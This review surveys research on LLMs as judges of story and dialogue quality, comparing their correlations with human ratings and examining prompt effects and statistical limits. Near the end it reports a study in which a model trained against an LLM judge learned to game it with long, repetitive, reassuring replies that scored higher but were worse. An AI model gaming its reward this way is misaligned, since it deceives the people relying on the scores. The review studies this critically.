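Wang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Is ChatGPT a Good NLG Evaluator?*, tested ChatGPT on the ROCStories half of OpenMEVA in February and March 2023. The strongest of the older metrics in their comparison was perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text. The model reads the text from the start and assigns a probability to each word, given the words before it. For a text of N words,

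perplexity = exp[ −(1/N) × Σ ln p(wordᵢ given the words before it) ]

If the model gives every word a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20, as if the model were choosing among 20 equally likely words each time. Fluent, ordinary prose has low perplexity, so researchers treat a lower value as better.

Perplexity needs no human-written reference, which suits stories, but it can reward repetition because a sentence that repeats an earlier one is easy to predict. Guan and colleagues inserted repeated phrases and sentences into human stories and found that scores based on an ordinary GPT-2's perplexity tended to favour the damaged versions, with a correlation of −0.19 with the correct labels.

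For their main result, Wang and colleagues correlated ChatGPT's scores with human scores across the five stories that continue each opening, then averaged the correlations over all openings. The average Spearman correlation was 0.507 for ChatGPT, 0.324 for perplexity and 0.014 for ROUGE-1, which counts shared single words. When they pooled all the stories instead, the correlations were 0.471 for ChatGPT and 0.306 for perplexity. Both methods compare scores for individual stories.

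ChatGPT clearly beat perplexity, but its lead over UNION was much smaller. Guan and colleagues had obtained better results on these stories with UNION, a small model trained to distinguish human-written stories from damaged ones, than with perplexity. On the ROCStories half, UNION's Pearson correlation was 0.41 and the comparable figure for ChatGPT is 0.49, although ChatGPT needed no special training.

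These correlations may also come partly from telling the five systems apart. When Guan and colleagues calculated the correlation separately for each system's stories, UNION's fell from 0.41 to between 0.10 and 0.32. Wang and colleagues did not report this breakdown for ChatGPT, so it is unclear how well the model ranked stories of similar quality.

The prompt also affected the correlation with human ratings. It was 0.507 when ChatGPT was asked for a score from 0 to 100, but 0.411 when the prompt also included a human-written reference story, perhaps because a good story need not resemble the reference. Wang and colleagues used ChatGPT's public website with its default settings, which they note makes their results hard to reproduce.

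### Single stories and whole systems on HANNA

Chhun, Suchanek and Clavel (2024), three of HANNA's four creators, used it to test LLM judges in *Do Language Models Enjoy Their Own Stories?*. They compared ChatGPT with three much smaller models that anyone can download. The best of the smaller models was StableBeluga-13B ("Beluga"), a 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 with extra training on instructions and answers. Each judge scored every story three times on each of the six dimensions. A detection method estimated that Beluga had seen only 4.4% of a WritingPrompts sample during its training, which eases the concern that it already knew the stories it was judging.

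On single stories, Beluga's Kendall correlation with the average human rating was 0.25, averaged over the six dimensions. Ignoring ties, Beluga and the human raters put five out of every eight pairs of stories in the same order, compared with four expected from guessing. Mistral-7B reached 0.20, ChatGPT 0.18 and Llama-2-13B 0.16. None of the older metrics exceeded 0.18.

At system level, Beluga's correlation rose to 0.70, compared with 0.57 for BARTScore, the best older metric, which is built on an earlier language model. Chhun and colleagues conclude that LLM judges are still too unreliable to evaluate a single story but are the best available substitute for people when comparing systems.

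That conclusion fits Beluga better than ChatGPT, whose system-level results varied greatly between dimensions:

| Dimension | Beluga-13B, system level | ChatGPT, system level |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 0.49 | 0.07 |
| Coherence | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Empathy | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| Surprise | 0.73 | 0.07 |
| Engagement | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Complexity | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Average | 0.70 | 0.46 |

Ten systems make 45 pairs. On coherence, where the correlation was 0.73, ChatGPT put 39 of them in the same order as the human raters. On relevance and surprise, where the correlation was 0.07, it got 24 pairs right and 21 wrong each time, which is close to chance. Chhun and colleagues found ChatGPT's weak performance hard to explain because OpenAI discloses little about the model. One possible cause is that ChatGPT gave HANNA's stories an average of only 1.52 out of 5, and scores so close to the minimum leave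 little room to separate a poor system from a very poor one.

### A human baseline of 0.73

To put Beluga's correlation of 0.70 in context, Chhun and colleagues correlated each individual human rating with the average of all three and got 0.73 at system level. By this measure, Beluga seems to do almost as well as a person.

They call the human figure an upper bound because each rater's own score is part of the average. This inflates the correlation considerably. If three raters assigned their scores at random, the expected Pearson correlation between one rater's scores and the average would still be 1/√3, or about 0.58. A new rater, whose scores were not part of the average, would do worse than 0.73. Beluga's scores were not part of the average either, which makes its result more impressive.

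But a model can score higher than 0.73. When Chhun and colleagues also asked Beluga to explain its ratings, its average correlation rose to 0.78. A single person has quirks that the other raters don't share, while a model's ratings are more stable and may be closer to average taste. So the comparison suggests that Beluga ranks these ten systems about as well as one crowd worker would, but it doesn't show that Beluga could replace the panel of three, whose average rating served as the correct answer.

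The system-level evidence is also statistically weak. Chhun and colleagues used the Williams test, which checks whether one judge's correlation with the human ratings is higher than another's, allowing for the correlation between the two judges' scores. For single stories, they found strong evidence that Beluga correlated better with the human ratings than many of the older metrics did (p < 0.01). For whole systems, every p-value was above 0.11, including the one for the comparison with BARTScore. Beluga's lead of 0.13 over BARTScore means it ranked about three more of the 45 pairs of systems the way humans did, and a different choice of systems could easily have erased that lead.

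Chhun and colleagues reply that system-level figures use averages over many stories, and each average contains more information than a single rating. But there were only ten systems, and they differed widely in quality, which made them much easier to tell apart than two good systems would be. Beluga, for example, gave GPT-2's stories an average of 2.63 and those of another system, HINT, only 1.49.

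### The judge's explanations

Chhun and colleagues suspect that LLM judges respond mainly to vocabulary, grammar and sentence structure, whichever dimension the prompt names. The judges' scores could still correlate decently with human ratings, because human raters may also favour well-written stories on every dimension.

Three crowd workers checked each of 100 randomly chosen explanations by Beluga for five kinds of error. Beluga had written these explanations with HANNA's detailed rating guidelines in its prompt.

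| Error | Share of explanations |
|---|---|
| Poor syntax | 2% |
| Incoherence | 11% |
| Not following the guidelines | 13% |
| Repetitive or superfluous text | 20% |
| Unsubstantiated claims | 31% |

"Unsubstantiated" here means that the explanation did not refer explicitly to anything in the story to support its reasoning, not that the story contradicted it, which would be worse. The workers also agreed less about this kind of error than about any other. Still, readers can't use an explanation to check a score if it never mentions the story. With this prompt, Beluga also gave no explanation for 40% of its ratings, although the prompt called for one.

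Beluga's explanations did differ by dimension. Those about empathy mentioned emotions, and those about surprise mentioned twists and endings. But some of their most typical phrases, such as "completely obvious", also appear in the guidelines, so part of this variety may come from the model repeating its instructions. The study has no human explanations for comparison, and crowd workers might also have written vague reasons for a fair number of their scores.

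### Training a judge on human ratings

An obvious remedy for a judge whose scores correlate only weakly with people's is to train it on human ratings. Deering and Penn (2025), in *An Analysis of Scoring Methods for Reranking*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on part of HANNA and tested it on held-out stories. The item-level Kendall correlations were 0.18 for relevance, about 0.30 for coherence, empathy and surprise, 0.33 for engagement and 0.39 for complexity. The average is about 0.30, a little higher than Beluga's 0.25 without such training.

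The improvement did not carry over well to other stories. On OpenMEVA, the trained judge's item-level Pearson correlation was 0.23, even though Deering and Penn had fitted the weights of its six scores to OpenMEVA's single quality rating. UNION had reached 0.41 on one half of that dataset and 0.33 on the other.

Deering and Penn then tested whether the judge was useful for writing stories. A language model wrote several versions of each passage, and a scoring method chose which to keep. They compared the trained judge with two simpler methods, both using an untrained model. In one, the model gave a score from 1 to 5. In the other, the score was the model's probability of answering "yes" to yes-or-no questions, such as whether a planned event had happened in the passage. Sixty-four people read stories produced with all three methods. Their ratings for coherence, relevance and empathy did not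 differ significantly between methods, but the trained judge's stories came last when readers ranked them by how likely they would be to buy them.

This is a hard test for a judge trained on HANNA, because it learned from ratings of whole stories but had to score single passages. The experiment also had no comparison with stories written without selection, so all three methods may have helped equally or not at all.

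Training has worked better on StoryER, another dataset of rated stories. *CoKe* (2025) describes small models trained to list keywords about a story, write a reason, and then rate one aspect of the story. They repeat this with different keywords and combine the scores. These models reached human-level performance on single stories, and their ratings correlated with the human raters' about twice as strongly as GPT-4's did.

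### Newer judges on single stories

Most later studies collected a small set of human ratings to check one particular judge, so their figures are based on different stories, raters and coefficients. The survey by Liu, Joshi and Dawson (2026), *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding*, covers one of the better-known examples, the Psychological Depth Scale, which measures how strongly a story affects its readers. People's ratings on the scale had an agreement of 0.72. LLM judges' ratings had an average item-level correlation of 0.51 with people's, and up to 0.68 for empathy. Agreement and correlation are different measures, so we can't use the gap between 0.72 and 0.51 to measure how far the judges fell short.

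*Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output* (2025) allows a fairer comparison. Two computer science students and a small OpenAI model followed the same instructions to rate 50 samples based on TinyStories, a collection of very simple stories. The students' scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.73 with each other, while the model's had a correlation of 0.53 with the students' average. The paper says this confirms that the model is a valid substitute. But by the formula used earlier for a fourth teacher, adapted to a panel of two, an equally good third student should reach about 0.78, well above the model's 0.53.

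The best result for a more recent model comes from *Retell, Reward, Repeat* (2026), which tested judges on 200 stories with three human raters each. Gemini-3-Flash, a Google model from 2025, had an average item-level Spearman correlation of 0.44 with the median human score, while two smaller judges built for evaluation reached only 0.25 and 0.30. Individual raters averaged 0.40 with the median of the other two. Gemini therefore seems to have done about as well as one human rater on these stories, though its target was again slightly easier, a median of three scores instead of two. It is less clear how good a judge this makes Gemini, because a typical rater is easier to match when the raters agree so little with each other.

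Recent models have not always done so well. Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, collected human ratings on 11 dimensions for 100 human-written stories from WritingPrompts and 100 stories by five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The judge was a single large open model. On the human-written stories, its item-level Kendall correlation with the human ratings was highest for elaboration, at 0.31, and was 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise.

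These figures are close to Beluga's 0.25 on HANNA, but this test is harder, so judges may still have improved. HANNA mixes the work of ten systems of very different quality, while these 100 stories all came from Reddit writers. UNION's correlations also dropped sharply when it ranked stories from a single source.

The judge's scores for the stories by recent models barely varied. It gave all 100 stories full marks on six dimensions, including creativity, originality and fluency, so correlations with human ratings cannot be calculated for those dimensions. The human raters saw differences between the stories and gave them an average of 3.27 for creativity. This problem cannot show up in the old datasets because they contain no machine-written stories that good. However, Tutone and colleagues tested only one judge, and a stronger one might use more of the scale.

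### Agreement on simpler questions

Some researchers avoid the problem by asking the judge for something simpler than a quality rating. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026) used Gemma-3-12B, a small Google model, to answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether a story was complete, and to label its genre, tone and style. They checked its answers by hand on 100 stories. The judge matched the human labels 89.9% of the time, while the human annotators matched each other 91.6% of the time.

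This is item-level agreement on labels, so it can't be compared with the correlations above. It also includes agreement by chance, which is probably high on some questions. For example, the judge labeled more than 99% of the stories by most of the models in the study as coherent. The figures for genre, tone and style are more informative. On those questions, the judge agreed with the combined human label 85.4% of the time, while individual annotators agreed with each other 84.8% of the time.

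In a small system-level test from the same study, human evaluators rated sets of stories from three training methods for quality and diversity. Their ratings put the methods in the same order as the automatic scores on both measures. However, one method was easy to tell apart because it left so many stories unfinished, and two were nearly tied on quality. The sizes of the gaps matched less well than the order. On diversity, the new method led the runner-up by 31% in the human ratings and 10.5% in the automatic ones. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos suggest that people give less credit for variety when the stories are poor.

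*Steering Readerly Dynamics* (2026) used adapted versions of HANNA's six questions to collect human ratings of newly written suspense and humour, and checked its own LLM judge against them. It compared system-level averages, but used only eight story openings per genre, while HANNA had 96 prompts. Averages over so few stories are much noisier, so a judge could rank the methods differently from people by chance.

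## Correlation with existing human ratings of dialogue

A rater can judge a story on its own but needs the preceding conversation to judge a reply. "So do I" may be a natural answer or make no sense, depending on what came before it. Researchers therefore collect ratings of dialogue at two levels. At turn level, a rater reads the conversation so far and scores the next reply. At dialogue level, the rater reads and scores the whole conversation.

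Whole conversations need their own ratings because they can go wrong even when each reply looks acceptable. In *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), simulated users defended dubious behaviour to chatbots and grew more heated from turn to turn. The chatbots mostly stayed safe and polite but struggled more and more to combine empathy with ethical guidance. Someone rating each reply separately could easily have missed this.

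The distinction between turn level and dialogue level is separate from the one between item-level and system-level correlation. Most of the correlations below are item-level, where an item is one reply at turn level and one conversation at dialogue level.

### Three sets of ratings from 2020

Much of the early evidence comes from three sets of ratings that Shikib Mehri and Maxine Eskenazi published in 2020. The first, FED, contains 125 conversations. A person talks to the chatbot Meena in 40 of them and to the chatbot Mitsuku in 44, and two people talk to each other in the other 41. Raters scored each conversation on ten qualities, such as coherence, likability and recovery from errors, and on overall quality. They also scored three individual replies from each conversation.

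The other two sets cover single replies only. In Topical-Chat, the speakers draw on supplied facts about a topic. In PersonaChat, each speaker has a short invented profile, such as that of a museum guide who likes fancy tea. Three dialogue researchers rated whether each reply was understandable, natural and interesting, whether it fitted the context and used the supplied facts or profile, and how good it was overall.

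| Set | Rated texts | Raters per text | Agreement between raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| FED, turn level | 375 replies | 5 | Above 0.7, but 0.52 for understandability |
| FED, dialogue level | 125 conversations | 5 | Above 0.75, but 0.56 for consistency |
| Topical-Chat | 360 replies | 3 | 0.5 to 0.7 |
| PersonaChat | 300 replies | 3 | 0.3 to 0.7 |

The FED figures are Spearman correlations, so they can't be compared directly with the English teachers' low alphas. FED's raters may also have had an easier task, because its conversations come from two chatbots and from people. Part of any judge's correlation may come from telling these sources apart, as with the stories.

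### A very large model with three examples

In January 2023, Huynh, Jiao and colleagues, including Mehri and Eskenazi, tested several language models on these sets in *Understanding the Effectiveness of Very Large Language Models on Dialog Evaluation*. The largest model, TNLGv2, has 530 billion parameters. It had no special training in following instructions, so each prompt contained examples of rated dialogue for it to imitate. For the main test, they picked three FED examples by hand for each quality, with ratings ranging from bad to very good.

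They compared the models with an older automatic metric for FED, based on DialoGPT, a 762-million-parameter model trained on Reddit threads. The table gives Spearman correlations with the average human rating.

| Quality | DialoGPT, fine-tuned | TNLGv2, 530 billion | InstructGPT, 175 billion | Flan-T5, 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single replies: overall | 0.209 | 0.475 | 0.536 | 0.445 |
| Single replies: relevance | 0.152 | 0.300 | 0.471 | 0.435 |
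| Single replies: understandability | 0.111 | 0.036 | 0.382 | 0.297 |
| Conversations: overall | 0.443 | 0.688 | 0.690 | 0.585 |
| Conversations: coherence | 0.251 | 0.727 | 0.707 | 0.730 |
| Conversations: consistency | 0.116 | 0.382 | 0.517 | 0.410 |

TNLGv2 more than doubled the older metric's correlation on the overall quality of replies, but its understandability scores barely correlated with people's. Huynh and colleagues suspect that it had learned from text more formal than the casual chat in FED. The raters also agreed less about understandability than about any other turn-level quality, which makes their ratings harder to predict. This disagreement can't fully explain the weak result, though, because InstructGPT reached a correlation of 0.382 on the same ratings. The InstructGPT model was text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions and which preceded the davinci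 model that Chiang and Lee used.

Instruction training seems to have mattered more than size. Flan-T5, which was also instruction-trained, came close to TNLGv2 on overall turn quality with less than a hundredth of the parameters. The difference between InstructGPT and TNLGv2 was much larger on Topical-Chat and PersonaChat. InstructGPT's correlations with overall quality were 0.616 and 0.687, compared with 0.129 and 0.339 for TNLGv2 and 0.319 and 0.493 for the best earlier metrics.

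The choice of examples also had a large effect. TNLGv2's correlation on overall turn quality was 0.475 with hand-picked examples, 0.380 with random ones, and 0.514 with examples that a search formula chose for their similarity to the reply under test. With examples chosen by the formula, a version with 6.7 billion parameters reached 0.474, almost the same as the full model with hand-picked examples. These results therefore depend partly on having human ratings from similar conversations to put in the prompt, and they don't show how well a model judges dialogue from instructions alone.

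Correlations were higher for whole conversations than for single replies, even though conversations are longer and more complicated. FED's raters agreed more with each other about conversations, so there was a clearer pattern to match. Longer texts may also give a judge more evidence, since a weak chatbot can produce one good reply by luck but will probably make noticeable mistakes over a dozen turns.

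### Several scores from one prompt

Evaluating a reply on five qualities usually takes five separate questions to the model. Lin and Chen's LLM-Eval (2023) instead uses a single prompt to score several qualities. But the scores may then influence each other, so that a high mark for relevance leads the model to give a high mark for interest as well.

In *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Effectiveness of Large Language Models*, Zhang, D'Haro and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT and Google's PaLM 2 for five scores in one prompt. They asked freely downloadable models a separate yes-or-no question about each quality and used the probability of "yes" as the score. On FED, PaLM 2's scores for different qualities were very similar, and some pairs correlated above 0.9. Tulu's scores were also very similar, even though it was one of the models that answered a separate question about each quality. ChatGPT,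 which gave all its scores at once, came closest to the pattern in the human ratings. Using one prompt for all the scores therefore doesn't always make them similar, and it isn't the only reason they can be.

### Thirty judges and twelve datasets

Zhang and colleagues ran the broadest of the early tests, with 30 models and 12 datasets, six at each level. They also tested GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, on the data with human ratings. GPT-4 rated each item five times on a scale of 1 to 5, and they averaged the ratings.

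GPT-4's Pearson correlation with human ratings averaged 0.564 at turn level and 0.669 at dialogue level. ChatGPT came second, with 0.479 and 0.627. The last column of the table below gives the number of datasets that had human ratings for each dimension.

| Dimension | GPT-4 | ChatGPT | Datasets with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn level: relevance | 0.704 | 0.576 | 4 |
| Turn level: specificity | 0.342 | 0.408 | 1 |
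| Turn level: interestingness | 0.538 | 0.446 | 3 |
| Turn level: understandability | 0.558 | 0.424 | 3 |
| Turn level: overall | 0.677 | 0.542 | 6 |
| Dialogue level: coherence | 0.760 | 0.650 | 1 |
| Dialogue level: engagingness | 0.689 | 0.647 | 1 |
| Dialogue level: diversity | 0.534 | 0.551 | 1 |
| Dialogue level: informativeness | 0.620 | 0.570 | 1 |
| Dialogue level: overall | 0.744 | 0.715 | 1 |

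GPT-4's ratings correlated most with human ratings on relevance, coherence and overall quality, and least on specificity (whether a reply is specific to its context) and diversity. The low correlations come from the FED dataset, where the human raters' agreement was above 0.7 on specificity and 0.79 on diversity, so disagreement among the raters doesn't explain them.

All the dialogue-level figures come from FED's 125 conversations. With so few, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-4's correlation of 0.744 on overall quality runs from about 0.65 to 0.81, which includes ChatGPT's 0.715. The comparison is somewhat more reliable than the interval suggests because both models scored the same conversations, but GPT-4's lead could still be due to chance. Its turn-level lead in overall quality is larger and comes from six datasets.

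Zhang and colleagues conclude that automatic dialogue evaluation remains an open problem because even GPT-4's average correlation with human ratings is not above 0.8. Whether 0.8 is a fair target depends on how well a person would do. For the coherence of FED's conversations, agreement among the raters was above 0.8. If that figure is the correlation between any two raters, then by the formula used earlier for a fourth teacher, an equally good sixth rater should correlate with the average of the first five at about 0.87. If it is the correlation between one rater and the rest of the group, the target is closer to 0.8. GPT-4's correlation of 0.76 is below both targets, though only slightly below the second.

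At turn level, the average of a model's scores on the four narrower dimensions predicted people's overall ratings at least as well as an overall score requested directly from the model. Averaging raised the correlation from 0.404 to 0.476 for Chimera, a 13-billion-parameter model, and from 0.542 to 0.564 for ChatGPT.

### GPT-4 in place of the human raters

The results for the other 30 models rely partly on ratings by GPT-4 instead of people, a problem that GPT-4's own results avoid. Zhang and colleagues wanted ratings for five dimensions in each of the 12 datasets, or 60 sets in all, but human ratings covered only 22, so they had GPT-4 produce the other 38. At dialogue level, GPT-4 rated 1,905 of the 2,030 conversations, and people rated only FED's 125. Some of those 1,905 conversations already had human ratings, but the researchers replaced them because each conversation had only one rater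 or the raters agreed poorly.

The main ranking of the 30 models therefore largely measures how closely they agree with GPT-4. Using it as evidence that language models can replace people is circular, because it assumes that one of them already can. Many of the smaller models were also trained on text written by OpenAI's models, so they may share some of GPT-4's tendencies. Tulu's training data, for example, included output from davinci, ChatGPT and GPT-4.

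Combining human and GPT-4 ratings makes the models look much better at judging specificity than they do on the human ratings alone. Of the six turn-level datasets, only FED had human ratings of specificity, and ChatGPT's correlation with them was 0.408. Its average across all six was 0.578, so it averaged about 0.61 on the five that GPT-4 had rated. Tulu's correlation was 0.193 with the human ratings and about 0.47 with GPT-4's. The datasets differ in other ways, so the source of the ratings may not account for the whole increase.

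One of the two reasons Zhang and colleagues gave for trusting GPT-4 as a substitute was that its five rounds of ratings correlated with each other at more than 0.65, which they describe as good agreement between annotators. But five runs of one model are less independent than ratings from five people. If the model misunderstands a question, it will probably do so in every run, and the agreement between runs will make the mistaken ratings look reliable.

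Their second reason is better. On FED, they ranked the models once by agreement with people and once by agreement with GPT-4. The rankings correlated above 0.85 on every dimension except specificity, where the correlation was 0.551. So on most dimensions, GPT-4's ratings could be used to tell which models were better judges. This was a fairly easy test, since the weakest models had almost no correlation with either people's or GPT-4's ratings and would come last in both rankings. It also covers only FED, where the human raters agreed well, whereas many of GPT-4's ratings were for datasets where the existing human ratings had not been good enough.

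Some of the study's conclusions hold despite the circularity, because people had rated overall quality in all six turn-level datasets. On those ratings alone, PaLM 2 and ChatGPT still beat every downloadable model. Training on instructions also still helped, raising the correlation of LLaMA, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, from 0.018 to 0.386. But Zhang and colleagues found that none of the judges reliably detected deliberate damage to a dialogue, so a decent correlation does not guarantee that a judge will detect obvious faults.

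### Why the studies of 2026 disagree

Newer studies reach very different conclusions about LLM judges of dialogue. Zhang and Traum (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation in Retrieval-Augmented Personalized Dialogue*, report "very high correlations" between human ratings and those of two LLM judges, and recommend replacing BLEU and ROUGE with such judges. Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026), in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, found that the ratings of even Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest judge they tried, had a correlation with human ratings of only 0.34 for a reply's intentionality and 0.35 for its style.

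Agreement looks even weaker in two studies of simulated consultations. In *StoryMI* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a judge's ratings of the empathy and naturalness of therapy sessions were almost unrelated to those of experts. *A French OSCE Dialogue Dataset and Controllable Virtual Patient System* (Bonzi, Bourgeade and colleagues, 2026) found that people who rated practice consultations for medical students barely agreed with each other.

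| Study | What people rated | Source of the texts | Agreement between people | Judge's correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Traum | 60 replies, 3 in each of 20 conversations | Two systems and a person | 0.44 | 0.29 to 0.54 |
| Gandhi and colleagues | 50 samples at turn level | Based on DailyDialog, a set of everyday conversations | Not reported | 0.34 and 0.35; above 0.5 on two other measures |
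| Meng and colleagues | 120 whole conversations | Six models | Kappa of 0.51 | 0.01 to 0.43 |
| Bonzi and colleagues | 12 whole conversations | Students and models | −0.13 to 0.13 | 0.08 to 0.76 |

The first two studies differ much less in their numbers than in their wording. Zhang and Traum had two people and two reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, rate the replies for overall quality. The four correlations between a person and a model average 0.43, so the models agreed with the people about as well as the people agreed with each other (0.44). This is a good result, but 0.43 is not a very high correlation, and Gandhi and colleagues' 0.34 and 0.35 are not far below it.

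Zhang and Traum also used a stricter method than most. They calculated the correlation separately for the replies from each source and averaged the three results, so a judge could not raise its correlation just by rating the person's replies above the systems'. All four raters did rate the person's replies higher. They also gave the simpler system a slightly higher average than the more elaborate one, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

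Small samples make all these figures uncertain. With 20 replies from each source, a correlation must exceed about 0.44 to be statistically significant. Individual human–model correlations range from 0.07 to 0.73, depending on the pair of raters and the source of the replies. Zhang and Traum found no significant differences between the human–model correlations and concluded that the evaluations were statistically indistinguishable, but a test with so few replies would detect only large differences.

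The same caution applies to Gandhi and colleagues' split between good and bad measures. Claude's correlations were above 0.5 when it rated how similar a reply was in meaning to what the person had really said next, and how much of the same information it contained. Those questions are simpler because Claude can compare the reply with the real one. But with 50 samples, a correlation of 0.34 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.07 to 0.56, and one of 0.5 has an interval of about 0.26 to 0.68. These intervals overlap, so Claude may not have been worse at rating intentionality and style.

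#### How well a perfect judge could do

Disagreement between raters limits any judge's correlation with them. Suppose that each rater's score is the true quality of a text plus some random error, and that two raters correlate at r. A judge that knew the true quality exactly should then correlate with the average of k raters at

√[k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)]

In the French study, two raters without medical training scored each conversation. Their agreement, measured by an intraclass correlation (1 is perfect agreement, around 0 is none), was 0.13 for naturalness, −0.13 for fluency and −0.04 for coherence. The formula gives a limit of about 0.48 for naturalness. The raters had no measurable agreement on fluency or coherence for a judge to match.

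Yet the judge, GPT-4o-mini, had a Pearson correlation of 0.76 with the average human rating of coherence. With only 12 conversations, this is probably due to luck or one or two unusual cases, especially as the Spearman correlation was just 0.45. The study's low correlation for naturalness, 0.08, is equally uninformative, because either the judge or the ratings could have been bad.

In the therapy study, however, human disagreement doesn't explain the poor results. Two experts in clinical psychology rated 120 conversations between a simulated therapist and a simulated client. They agreed best, with a kappa of 0.79, on whether the therapist followed the principles of motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that helps clients find their own reasons to change. If we treat that kappa as a correlation, a perfect judge should have reached a correlation of about 0.94 with the experts' ratings.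 GPT-5-Nano, a small OpenAI model, reached 0.11, and GLM-5, from a different developer, reached 0.17. With 120 conversations, neither figure is significantly different from zero.

#### What the judge has to notice

The same judges did better on two other qualities, depth and the client's progress. GPT-5-Nano's correlation with the experts was 0.33 or 0.37 for depth and 0.36 or 0.43 for progress, depending on which of the paper's two analyses one uses. GLM-5 reached 0.54 on progress. Meng and colleagues suggest that depth and progress are easier to observe in the text, while empathy and naturalness are subtler.

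The near-zero correlation for empathy may have a simpler explanation, which is that the scores barely varied. The experts gave two of the six models' conversations averages of 4.97 and 4.95 out of 5, and GPT-5-Nano gave its own conversations 4.90. Tutone and colleagues' judge had the same problem. The correlation therefore doesn't show that GPT-5-Nano can't recognise empathy.

GPT-5-Nano fails more clearly on naturalness. The experts gave its conversations an average of 3.20, while the model gave them about 4.4. In one of these conversations, the therapist keeps answering with some version of "That sounds like a solid plan", and the client repeats the same breathing exercise without getting any further. The human ratings were 1 for naturalness and 2 for everything else, while GPT-5-Nano gave 4 for depth and 5 for everything else. Most of the therapist's replies would pass if read separately,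 but a dialogue-level rating should catch the repetition. Meng and colleagues chose this conversation as an example of low quality, so it doesn't show how common such mistakes are.

Judges seem to do best when the question is concrete. Bonzi and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini mark 67 recorded consultations against the examiners' checklists, with items such as whether the student asked about allergies. Its agreement with the human evaluators was moderate across all the consultations, with an intraclass correlation of 0.41, but reached 0.85 for those with a patient and no documents to interpret. The other cases were harder, perhaps because the judge had only transcripts.

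Other researchers are moving towards questions with no such checklist. For *EmplifAI* (She, Pereira and colleagues, 2026), a set of Japanese conversations with patients who have chronic illnesses, Gemini-2.5-Flash rated how much a reply would calm the patient and whether it responded to the patient's exact emotion. Good results on relevance or coherence are weak evidence that a judge can answer questions like these.

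#### When a model learns from the judge

Gandhi and colleagues then tested whether a judge's scores were good enough to use in training. They trained a small model to predict what a person would say next in a conversation, rewarding it for high scores on the two measures where Claude's scores had best matched people's. Claude was too expensive to use throughout training, so they used a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, as the judge. Its scores on those measures correlated with Claude's at more than 0.5.

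The scores rose steadily during training, but the replies got worse. The model learned to write long, repetitive answers full of needless reassurance, and sometimes put several alternative replies in parentheses. Two people compared its replies with what the speaker had really said, without knowing which was which. The model won 36.5% of these comparisons before training and none after training with the judge. A version trained simply to predict the real replies won 47.25%.

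A stronger judge might have prevented some of this, since the same tricks worked less well on Claude. But the researchers had checked their judges on replies written before this training began, and the training produced a kind of reply the check had not covered.

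## Controlled experiments: changing the instructions and damaging the text

Correlation studies take the prompt and the texts as they are, so when a judge's scores differ from people's, they can't show whether the cause was the wording of the question, a fault in the text that the judge overlooked, or something irrelevant, such as which of two answers came first. In controlled experiments, researchers change one of these at a time. They may reword the question but keep the stories or replies the same, damage the text but keep the question the same, or show the same two answers in the opposite order.

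### Personas, explanations and temperature

Chiang and Lee tried two small changes to the prompt for davinci, the stronger of their two InstructGPT judges. One added a sentence telling the model that it was a human worker hired to rate the story fragment, and the other asked it to explain its decision. They also varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random each word choice is. At 0, the model always picks the most probable word.

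Each cell below gives the mean for human stories, the mean for GPT-2 stories and, in brackets, the gap between them.

| Setting | Grammaticality | Cohesiveness | Likability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, temperature 1 | 4.22 / 4.07 (0.15) | 4.54 / 4.26 (0.28) | 3.99 / 3.84 (0.15) | 4.40 / 4.02 (0.38) |
| With persona | 4.29 / 4.01 (0.28) | 4.60 / 4.27 (0.33) | 4.05 / 3.87 (0.18) | 4.55 / 4.25 (0.30) |
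| With explanation | 4.24 / 4.05 (0.19) | 4.61 / 4.32 (0.29) | 4.15 / 3.98 (0.17) | 4.35 / 4.03 (0.32) |
| Original prompt, temperature 0 | 4.07 / 3.99 (0.08) | 4.49 / 4.09 (0.40) | 3.95 / 3.82 (0.13) | 4.32 / 3.92 (0.40) |

No average rating changed by more than 0.23, and the human-written stories scored higher in every setting. Chiang and Lee conclude that comparisons are meaningful as long as every story is rated with the same instructions.

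Human and GPT-2 stories need to be scored with the same prompt and settings, because changing these can shift the scores by about as much as the gap between the two kinds of story. Adding the persona nearly doubled the gap in grammaticality, and a temperature of 0 roughly halved it. GPT-2's stories scored 3.98 for likability when the prompt asked for an explanation, and human stories scored 3.99 with the original prompt, so a researcher who compared those two scores would see almost no difference. The averages also don't show whether a new wording changed which stories scored high.

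### Longer instructions for rating stories

Chhun and colleagues tested four prompts on the HANNA stories. The first gave a short definition of one quality and asked for a rating of it from 1 to 5. The second also asked for an explanation. The third added the detailed guidelines that HANNA's human raters had used, and the fourth replaced those guidelines with the human story for the same premise, as a reference.

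For single stories, asking for an explanation hardly changed the correlation with human ratings. The guidelines lowered it for all four judges, and so, in most cases, did the human story. The system-level correlations, averaged over the six qualities, were:

| Judge | Rating only | With explanation | With explanation and guidelines | With explanation and human story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beluga-13B | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
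| Llama-2-13B | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| ChatGPT | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.53 |

With only ten systems, most of these differences could be due to chance, but every judge's figure was lowest with the guidelines. This is odd, because the human raters had followed the same guidelines. Chhun and colleagues call the result counter-intuitive but don't explain it.

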